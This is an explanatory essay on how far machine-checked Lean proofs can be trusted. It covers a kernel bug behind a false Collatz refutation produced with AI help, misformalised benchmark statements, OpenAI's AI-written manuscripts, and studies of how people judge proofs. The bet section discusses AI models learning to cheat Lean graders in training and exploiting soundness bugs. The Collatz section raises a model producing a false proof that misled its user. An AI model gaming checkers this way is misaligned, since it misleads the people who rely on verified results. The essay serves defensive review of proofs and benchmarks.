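People and AI systems have also produced bogus proofs of results that others cared about. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced the output with a missing theorem that Rute described on Lean Zulip. Lean no longer has that fault, and the kernel had not accepted anything false, because it never received a proof of the theorem. The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 was more serious because the kernel accepted it.

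The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by three and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind the proof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, according to de Moura's postmortem, which Tildes excerpts. The developers released a repaired version the same day.

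The missing check was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, such as a type of trees that contain lists of trees. The kernel handles such a definition by replacing "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. When the definition used a type with a phantom parameter (one that the type's elements never use) in place of "list", that parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked whether the user's argument for it was correctly typed. The repaired kernel checks these arguments too.

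Nanoda did check them, but it had a different bug in the code that extracts a component from a record. A proof that extracts a component also includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen reported this bug separately, and nanoda's developers fixed it a week before anyone reported the bug in the official kernel.

Lean4Lean, the third well-known checker, would not have caught the error either. It had the same missing check as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the program probably shares some of the original's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". By late November it rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena. It also wrongly rejected seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but does not threaten soundness.

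In March, de Moura had claimed that every bug in the official kernel had been caught by some independent kernel. That was still literally true after July, because the then-current version of nanoda rejected Kumar's proof, but this was partly luck. If Kumar had published two weeks earlier, the proof would have passed the official kernel, the newest version of nanoda, and probably Lean4Lean. De Moura now adds that people who rely on a second kernel need current versions of both. Lean's advice for anyone who has to allow for malicious proofs is similar. But frequent updates also carry a risk, because someone who wanted a false proof accepted could try to tamper with a checker's next release instead of looking for a bug.

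Accounts differ on whether Kumar knew that the proof was false when he published it. Lean's release notes credit him with discovering the kernel bug and describe the proof as a demonstration that unrelated bugs in two checkers can be exploited at once. A co-author of a later bet about Lean says that Kumar used the bug tongue in cheek to help launch his company, whose product uses Candle, the verified checker he helped to develop. De Moura, who says less, reports that Kumar thought it a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. This implies that the model played a large part in finding the combination, but not that it deceived him. The release notes make it likely that he knew, but they date from three days after he published, and neither they nor de Moura's postmortem includes a statement from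 Kumar about what he knew at the time.

Whether Kumar knew affects what the case shows about AI provers. If he did, an expert deliberately attacked two checkers with a model's help. If he did not, the model produced a false proof that misled its own user, which would be more worrying. In either case, the two kernels failed in the same way. Breitner suggested that the bugs were found within days of each other because models strong enough to find them had just become available. The other discoveries of that summer fit his explanation well.

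### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether something worse would happen within a year. Max wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

- it claims a result significant enough that at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it;
- it passes Comparator;
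- it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug in Lean or because its statement is subtly wrong;
- the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

Max argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to find tasks on which a program can grade a model's answers automatically, and he thinks that proving theorems in Lean is the best such task in the world. Training of this kind has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. OpenAI has already reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max notes that it is unclear whether people found all of them deliberately or a model found some while cheating in training.

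He also draws on his experience in computer security, where attackers often succeed by breaking an assumption that nobody thought to question. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads parts of a memory chip to change nearby data it has no access to. He can imagine a harmless-looking proof tactic that corrupts memory in an equally subtle way. Since models are improving quickly, he expects one of their tricks to get past a first reading by experts.

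Thomas writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and he agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs, and expects AI systems to find them and use them to cheat. But he is betting that experts will notice in time, mainly because a trick that fools the kernel must also look normal under every other kind of inspection to go unnoticed. The faulty definition in the Collatz proof fails one such inspection: if someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean source, the front end reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An investigator could automate this test and run it on every definition in a suspicious proof.

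The operations that allow a Lean file to interfere with its own checking have distinctive names, so a text search will often find them. A cheat can hide one operation behind another, but the second is usually just as easy to spot. Comparator exports plain data, which anyone can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine safely without running the prover's code.

Better checkers might make the bet irrelevant. Thomas mentions the effort to verify Lean4Lean and Breitner's project to translate inductive types into simpler ones, which a verified kernel for a simpler theory could then check. He does not count on either being ready in time.

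The Collatz case partly supports Thomas's view. Max himself says that anyone who reviewed that proof could tell it was cheating, and so could Anthropic's model Claude. But a sudden refutation of a famous conjecture is highly suspicious when extensive tests have found no counterexample. A false proof of a statement that everybody expects to be true would not raise the same suspicion. Thomas also worries about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since AI models can easily write more code than any group of people could read.

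The bet also covers only proofs that experts choose to examine. Experts will never examine most proofs written by AI systems, especially those about ordinary software, so a win for Thomas would not show that false proofs are being caught in general. He admits that he has thought less about errors in the trusted statement, which Comparator cannot detect.

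## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement says what was meant. Comparator cannot detect a misformalisation, which is a mistake in the trusted statement it starts from. The false Collatz proof stopped working once Lean's developers repaired the kernel, but a correct proof of the wrong statement passes every kernel, including a verified one.

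### A hypothesis that nothing satisfies

FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems stated in Lean, includes a problem about a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … For every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so a₁ = 2. The divisors of 2 are 1 and 2, so a₁ + a₂ = 4 and a₂ = 2. In the same way, a₃ = 6 and a₄ = 12. Each of these four terms is a multiple of its position, but proving this for every n takes some work.

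In Lean, two lines are enough to prove the formal version:

```
theorem divides (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The second and third lines give the hypothesis and the claim. The last two lines are the proof, which applies the hypothesis to n = 0 and simplifies the result. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and its mathematical library Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors. The sum is therefore 0, while 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis implies that 0 = 1. Anything follows from this, so the same two lines that prove n divides aₙ would also prove that n never divides aₙ.

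The proof is correct. No sequence satisfies the formal hypothesis, so it is vacuously true that every sequence satisfying it has the required property. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists the problem as defective because its formal version does not exclude n = 0. Another of the paper's examples, since corrected, concerns an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting any word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the requirement.

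### Subtraction that stops at zero

Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave the value undefined. Mathlib therefore sets both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because its theorems about division require a non-zero denominator wherever this matters. But they do change the meaning of a textbook formula if someone copies it without adding the conditions the textbook takes for granted.

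Another FormalMath problem compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 for positive whole numbers a, and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5 for positive whole numbers b. Every member of M is in N, because b = a + 2 gives a² + 1. N also contains 1, which M does not, so M is strictly contained in N. The formal version calculates with natural numbers:

| b | b² − 4b + 5, as intended | b² − 4b + 5, in Lean's natural numbers |
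|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2. M still contains 2, so the formal claim that M is contained in N is false. N is instead strictly contained in M, and an AI prover could prove this. Someone who asked the prover to prove or disprove the textbook's answer would receive a correct refutation.

### What it takes for a formula to match a sentence

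The philosopher Georg Brun distinguishes between correct and adequate formalisations of an ordinary sentence. Roughly, a formula is correct if, given a key that specifies what its symbols stand for, it is true in exactly the situations where the sentence is true. An adequate formalisation must also be systematic, so that sentences with a similar structure receive similar formulas.

Correctness alone is too weak a test for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both true in every possible situation, so 0 = 0 would count as a correct formalisation of the theorem. It is not an adequate one, because nothing in it corresponds to "whole numbers" or "greater than 2". A reviewer therefore has to go through a formal statement part by part. The Lean version of the problem about divisors fails this check because nothing in it corresponds to the word "positive".

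No program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal one. A proof must start from statements in a formal language, so somebody first has to translate the informal statement. The program can then compare that translation with the original formal statement, but it still can't prove that the translation matches the informal statement.

A proof that two formal statements are equivalent may not show that they mean the same thing. If A and B are both theorems, "A if and only if B" is a theorem too, so a prover can show that every theorem it has proved is equivalent to 0 = 0. An equivalence proof is useful if it uses only easy steps, such as replacing terms by their definitions, or if the problem is still open. If nobody can prove either of two versions of a conjecture, a proof that they are equivalent is good evidence that they express the same thing.

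### What the screen shows

Reviewers usually read a statement on a screen, and the program that displays it is not part of the kernel. Randy Pollack made this point in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), where he separated whether a text is a derivation, which a machine can check, from what the derived formula means, which a person has to judge by reading some printed form of it.

Proof assistants leave out a lot when they display a statement. Lean's editor, for example, normally shows `1 / 2 = 0` without the type of the numbers. The statement is true for natural numbers, where division drops the remainder, and false for real numbers, but it looks the same in both cases. Users can also define their own notation, so a dishonest author could make a trivial theorem look like a famous conjecture.

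Freek Wiedijk later named a property after Pollack. Roughly, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can read the formulas it prints and get the same formulas back. Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) showed by example that many proof assistants lacked this property, and described a small change to their printing code that would provide it. For instance, the printer can read its own output back and add more detail if the result differs from the original formula.

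Comparator avoids this problem because it compares statements using Lean's internal data, not printed text. The person who wrote the trusted file still has to know what its notation means. Better printing would not have helped with the problem about divisors, because Lean already displays it exactly as its author wrote it.

### Audits of benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Because others have copied and corrected these sets, the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 statements in total. Some of the checking programs looked for risky operations. For a division, for example, they tried to prove that the denominator could not be zero, and reported the division only if they failed. Other programs looked for a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction in its hypotheses.

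The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 as certified, which means that a machine-checkable proof shows the defect. The certified findings are spread very unevenly:

| Version | Statements | Certified findings | Counterexamples among all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
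| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 141 | 55 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 | 5 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected by hand | 371 | 1 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 13 | 5 |
| miniF2F, later state of the same version | 488 | 6 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the certified findings are in ProverBench, apparently because its files declare axioms, 199 of which the checkers flagged. Declaring an axiom is a different mistake from mistranslating a problem.

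None of these numbers is an error rate, since one statement can produce several findings and the 13 versions overlap. For FormalMath, the certified findings concern at most 141 statements, or 2.5%. The true share of bad translations is probably higher, because a program can find a counterexample to a false statement but can't detect that a true statement leaves out half of the original problem. For example, a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem in miniF2F requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but several versions contain only the inequality.

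Sometimes the informal problem is wrong. A problem in ProverBench gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u are swapped in the given solution. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u, so u can be any integer.

The auditors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, seem to have made a mistake about one ProofNet exercise. Given a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space V, the exercise is to find a subspace of V that the map sends onto the map's whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the map's kernel (the vectors that the map sends to zero). The formal version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional, and the auditors write that the result needs this condition. But with the axiom of choice, which Lean's users normally accept, every subspace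 of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the kernel has both properties. The formal statement is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

A theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, and may be false, although they describe missing hypotheses as making a statement weaker and easier to prove. Their description is right for a missing part of the conclusion. In an example from CombiBench, the problem is to show that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The first formal version didn't require the 997 points to be different, so it was false. If they are all the same point, there is only one midpoint.

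Both kinds of error affect AI provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems that had certified defects and tested two provers on both versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, but neither solved any of the originals, which were impossible. In ProofNet, repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, so a plausible total score does not show that its statements are right.

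### AI systems as reviewers

An AI model can read an informal problem and its formal version together, which the checking programs cannot do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose errors were known from users' reports and comparisons of older versions with corrected ones. For each problem, they asked a model six questions, one for each type of error, which gave 552 answers to compare with the human labels.

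GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, and 54.6% of its answers were right overall. These figures imply that it gave roughly 320 warnings, about 77 of them correct, and missed about eight errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time without finding a single error.

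GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were best at noticing that a formal statement used the wrong definition. They were much worse at noticing a faulty translation of the logic, such as "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.57 for wrong definitions and 0.18 for faulty translations.

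The test probably somewhat understates the models' ability to find errors. If users had reported one error in a problem and overlooked another, a model that found the second would be marked wrong. Stronger models have also appeared since. But each of the 92 problems was included because somebody had already noticed an error or correction, and errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

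Given these results, a model is useful for deciding what a person should read first, but its approval is not enough to accept a statement. Approval from another copy of the AI system that translated the problem seems particularly weak evidence, since both copies could misread the problem in the same way.

### Erdős problems with more than one reading

Misformalisation matters more for open problems, because there is no known answer to check the statement against. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a project in which Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to formalise solutions to about ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle solved Problem 124 on its own, but only in a formal version weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found an easy proof. The project also exposed a missing hypothesis in Problem 56,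 and a condition in Problem 480 that excluded m = 0 where it should have excluded n = 0.

A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. But a statement that is slightly too weak may still need a long and difficult proof, and then nothing about the proof looks suspicious.

Some informal problems do not have a single correct formal translation. Adamczewski and Bloom review an earlier experiment in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously settled only four. Two of the others remain open because the agent proved only some of the parts or a variant of the question.

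The seventh, Problem 741, depends on the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to n belonging to the set approaches as n grows. For some sets the share never approaches a single value, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities, the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. In one part of the problem, the agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density. A kernel can confirm both results, but it cannot determine which one answers the question Erdős meant.

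Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with such ambiguities before testing any AI system. They took 50 of their 68 conjectures from Google DeepMind's public library of formal statements, and where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An AI system translated the remaining 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. He runs the website that collects these problems, so few people are better placed to judge. But estimating how often he is wrong would require a second expert to review the same statements independently.

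### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The rest had no machine-checked proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

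OpenAI made the first corrections a day later, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revising 14 others, in some cases to clarify the conditions of a theorem, as Techno-Science reports. The three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. This is expected, since a kernel would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign. But a single sign error is very little evidence about how reliable the two groups are, and readers had had only one day to look for errors.

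For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, a reviewer still has to check whether each formal theorem is the one the manuscript announces. This is a large task because there are many results from many fields, and Lean's library may not yet contain the definitions that a recent research topic needs. Whoever writes a missing definition can get it wrong, so the reviewer has to check it along with the theorem.

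In an earlier release, in August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. A small group of experts could read the formal statements for ten results, but reading them for hundreds would be much harder.

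In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

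If Hansen is right, the mismatch is in the proof and not the statement, so the theorem is still supported, but the paper's argument is not, because no kernel has checked it. Lean gives no assurance to somebody who wants to learn the method from the paper or use one of its intermediate results. In *Slopocalypse*, a post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, the writer mentions doubts about the Navier–Stokes formalisation and asks whether one can trust the hundreds of others.

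Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. A reviewer can still compare the formal theorem with the original open problem, which other mathematicians have usually stated clearly. This is probably better than comparing it with the manuscript anyway, because the manuscript's summary of what it proves could also be wrong.

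The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had recommended formal proofs wherever possible. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group did not endorse the results, and its members think machine-made arguments still need human understanding and collective checking.

### Ways to review a statement

Freezing a statement before anyone tries to prove it prevents a prover from replacing it with an easier one. It also prevents people from adjusting the statement until a proof succeeds, which can happen without any dishonesty. Jason Hickey directed a group of AI agents that built a verified compiler and designed a processor, with Lean checking their mathematical proofs. He forbade the agents to weaken a statement to make a proof possible (Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*). But freezing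 does not correct a statement that is already wrong, so the FormalMath problem about divisors would have stayed vacuous if it had been frozen.

Tests on known cases would have caught that mistake. The sequence that starts 2, 2, 6, 12 is supposed to satisfy the hypothesis, and anyone who tried to prove in Lean that it does would have failed at n = 0. For most theorems with hypotheses, proving that at least one example satisfies them is worthwhile. One can also test the conclusion on extreme cases, such as 997 points that all coincide. These tests take little work, and an AI system can write them. They are less useful when part of the conclusion is missing, because every example still passes.

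Changing Lean's settings can catch some mistakes even earlier. If an author mistypes the name of a type, Lean may treat the unknown name as a new variable and accept a theorem about arbitrary types. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching off the setting that allows this, so that a misspelling produces an error.

In independent restatement, a second person translates the problem without seeing the first translation, and a prover then tries to show that the two are equivalent. If one translator starts a sequence at 1 and the other at 0, the attempt will reveal the difference. The method doubles the translation work, and it misses errors that both translators make. Like independent checkers, translators are likely to make the same errors at difficult points, probably including conventions about zero. The comparison should also come before the proof, because any two proved statements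 are trivially equivalent.

Hickey uses restatement differently. His agents must supply a second version of each specification in simpler vocabulary, along with a kernel-checked proof that the original implies it. The reader then needs to understand only the simpler version, which can claim less than the original but never more. This helps with long technical statements, but the reader still needs to read carefully, since the simpler version can also have a vacuous hypothesis. The only evidence for the method is Hickey's account of his own five-week project, and he is a specialist in formal methods.

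Any of these reviews can fail if a definition is wrong. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) give the example of the theorem `mul x y = mul y x`. If `mul` is not defined as multiplication, the theorem does not show that multiplication is commutative. They recommend proving that a definition has all the properties one expects.

Some properties are much more informative than others. A proof that `mul` is commutative would not rule out that somebody had defined it as addition, because addition is commutative too. For natural numbers, any operation that satisfies the two equations x · 0 = 0 and x · (y + 1) = x · y + x is multiplication, provided that addition is defined correctly, because the equations determine x · 1, then x · 2, and so on.

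Another good test is to prove that two definitions agree. In topology, a "perfect" set is a closed set with no isolated points. The original ProofNet used its own description of such sets because Mathlib had no definition of them, and a later version uses the one Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians switch freely between such descriptions on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent, and attempting the proof would expose a mistake in either one.

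Sometimes one can remove a definition from the final claim. Avigad and colleagues verified part of a system that lets a blockchain confirm that a program has run to completion. Their theorem relies on a formal description of how the program's virtual machine moves from one state to the next. In earlier work, some of them had used the same description to prove that particular programs meet their specifications. Combining the two results gives a theorem about what the program achieves, so a reader no longer has to judge the description of the machine, only the program's specification, which is usually shorter and closer to what the reader wanted to know.

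## Experiments on how people and AI systems judge proofs

Reviewers use judgement when they compare a formal statement with the original problem, as do logicians when they decide that a rule looks valid. Psychologists and education researchers have measured how much such judgements agree, mostly by giving people short proofs and asking whether they are valid.

### Twelve mathematicians and six short proofs

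In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave six proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. The researchers presented four as students' work and two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. Participants took as long as they liked, while cameras hidden in the screen recorded where they looked.

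| Theorem | Main weakness of the proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n | treats a number with remainder 1 as a multiple of 3 | 0 | 9 |
| The same | awkward wording | 7 | 11 |
| The same | gives no reason for its main step | 5 | 4 |
| The same | assumes that n is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The integral of 1/x is ln x + c | leaves definitions and limits unclear | 6 | 11 |
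| Infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | makes a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |

The proof about primes starts with the assumption that there are only finitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. Multiplying them together and adding 4 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The proof then relies on the false claim that every such number has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. For example, if 5 were the only prime of this form, the constructed number would be 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, although the theorem is true.

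The mathematicians also unanimously rejected the other two proofs with clear mistakes, while about half the students accepted each one. The mathematicians split almost evenly on the remaining three. With only 12 people from one university, the exact proportions mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain why they all agreed on some proofs and split almost evenly on others.

The students' eye movements may explain why they missed the mistakes. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, while the mathematicians spent 45% and moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Readers have to compare neighbouring lines to notice that a reason is missing between them. But the recordings can't show whether anyone who looked in the right place understood what was wrong.

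### Disagreement about what may be left out

The third proof in the table has essentially one step, from n² = n · n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This step is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but nothing about primes appears in the proof. The same reasoning with 4 in place of 3 would be wrong, since 4 divides 2 · 2 but not 2.

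In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had given this proof to eight research mathematicians at a university in the southern United States and asked them to think aloud. All eight noticed that the theorem about primes would close the gap. Five still rejected the proof, though with reservations, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned. One who rejected it reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the theorem, so the student should have justified the step.

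Everyone in this group accepted that the step was true, but they disagreed about whether a student could take it for granted, which the instructions did not settle. The 5–7 vote therefore doesn't show that mathematicians can't judge whether one statement follows from another. A proof assistant removes this kind of disagreement about what can be assumed, because a formal proof must either cite the theorem about primes from the library or prove it.

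The proof about the integral of 1/x is harder to classify. For any k other than −1, one integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). The proof is an argument that this expression approaches ln x as k approaches −1. For x = 2, the expression is about 0.718 when k is −0.9 and 0.696 when k is −0.99, and ln 2 is about 0.693. One mathematician objected that textbooks usually define ln x as the integral of 1/x and then use it to define the exponential function, whereas this proof relies on properties of e with no indication of which definitions are being used. She still expected the argument to work.

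Her objection concerns the background a reader may assume. But the proof also treats y as a fixed number while k changes, and it assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. Both steps can be justified with some work. A "valid" vote could have come from someone who noticed these steps and thought them routine, which is a lenient standard, or from someone who didn't notice them, which is an error.

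In a later experiment, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two explanations by asking 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The experimenters then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds.

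If these mathematicians had simply overlooked a flaw, many should have changed their verdict once they saw it. The result is therefore good evidence that their standards differ, at least for this proof, although some may have been reluctant to retract an answer. Those who rejected the proof were also more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense because people who reject a proof have usually found a specific objection to it.

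### How far the agreement extends

The disagreements above are about proofs that researchers chose partly because their validity was debatable. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments of different kinds. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021) reports that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. More than 98% agreed on the other three, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples.

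Weber and Czocher also found that participants considered the visual and computer-assisted arguments unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Davies and colleagues conclude that mathematicians probably agree about most of the proofs they typically see. That seems right for short proofs, but none of these experiments used a long research proof with one subtle error in the middle, which is the case that matters most to a referee.

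Davies and colleagues collected 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by "proof", from 130 students and 45 mathematicians. Another 29 mathematicians compared the explanations two at a time. The experimenters split these judges randomly into two groups, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For judges who had not studied mathematics after the age of 16, the correlation was 0.39. Mathematicians broadly agree about what makes a good description of proof, but people who agree about a description can still apply it differently to the gap in a calculus proof.

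### Accepting a step without proving it

Agreement on a verdict need not mean that everyone has checked every step. Weber's eight mathematicians also read up to four more advanced arguments, and he counted 225 occasions on which one of them met an assertion whose validity they could judge. On 122 of these they accepted the assertion at once, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about six. The other 77 they accepted after giving some reason:

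| Reason for accepting the assertion | Occasions |
|---|---|
| a short proof | 15 |
| an informal argument that left out important details | 33 |
| examples only | 19 |
| something else | 10 |

One participant considered the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8, for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. He also tested whether every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number. After a few small cases, he said that 6 is "2 cubed times 3", which is actually 24, and accepted the claim. Both claims are true, so his methods did not lead him to a wrong conclusion.

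Even a great many examples can mislead. The number 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive n up to 10²⁵, but it is a square for some larger n. Weber notes that his participants did not choose their examples haphazardly, and suggests that they may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof. They may also have been satisfied that the claim was very probably true. His data can't distinguish these explanations, because he didn't ask how certain the participants were.

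None of the eight specialised in number theory or spent more than 20 minutes on any one proof, and half of them could not confirm one step in a proof published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Referees have weeks or months, so they should do better. But later readers may check less than one would expect. In an article on peer review in mathematics in *Social Studies of Science*, Greiffenhagen contrasts referees with researchers, who look for passages that might help their own work and don't read from start to end. A proof cited by hundreds of people may therefore have had only a few careful readers.

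People's descriptions of how they check proofs are not fully reliable either. Several of Weber's participants said that they skim a proof for its structure before examining the details. But in the eye-tracking experiment, the mathematicians first looked at a proof's last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. Inglis and Alcock suggest, among other explanations, that Weber's participants were describing how they read to understand a proof, or that the proofs in the experiment were too short to need skimming.

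### Believable conclusions

All three theorems in the Loughborough experiment were true. The mathematicians still rejected three bad proofs, so believing a theorem did not stop them from noticing clear mistakes. But the experiment included no false theorems for comparison, so it could not measure whether belief made them more lenient.

Psychologists have used syllogisms to measure how much people's belief in a conclusion affects their judgment of the argument for it. The best-known experiments are in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, 1983). One of the arguments they used was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Most people believe the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were cheap and not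 addictive, and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises would be true and the conclusion false.

Participants had to say whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The percentages show how often they said that it did:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

They accepted believable conclusions more often in both rows, and the difference was larger for invalid arguments. One explanation is that people examine an argument carefully only when they dislike its conclusion. Later experiments have repeatedly found the general effect, but psychologists disagree about its cause. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit used people's confidence ratings to argue that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to answer "valid" and does not change how well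 they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

Most participants in this research had no training in logic, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a mathematician would make such an error. Some evidence suggests that mathematicians adjust their scrutiny to the author. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, and four said they would more readily assume an odd step was wrong if a student had written it. This saves time when the author's record is informative, but it is riskier with an AI system that writes like an expert and makes different kinds of errors.

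### AI systems as graders

Developers would like AI systems to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, because experts are slow and expensive. They test AI graders by comparing their verdicts with human ones. The Open Proof Corpus, which Jasper Dekoninck, Ivo Petrov and colleagues published in 2025, contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly for competition problems, that people have marked as correct or incorrect. When two people marked the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time. The best AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time, and a much smaller model that the team trained on the human marks did about as well.

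The markers' agreement gives an estimate of their own error rate, but only if one assumes that they make mistakes independently. Let e be the probability that a marker is wrong about a proof. Two markers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9,

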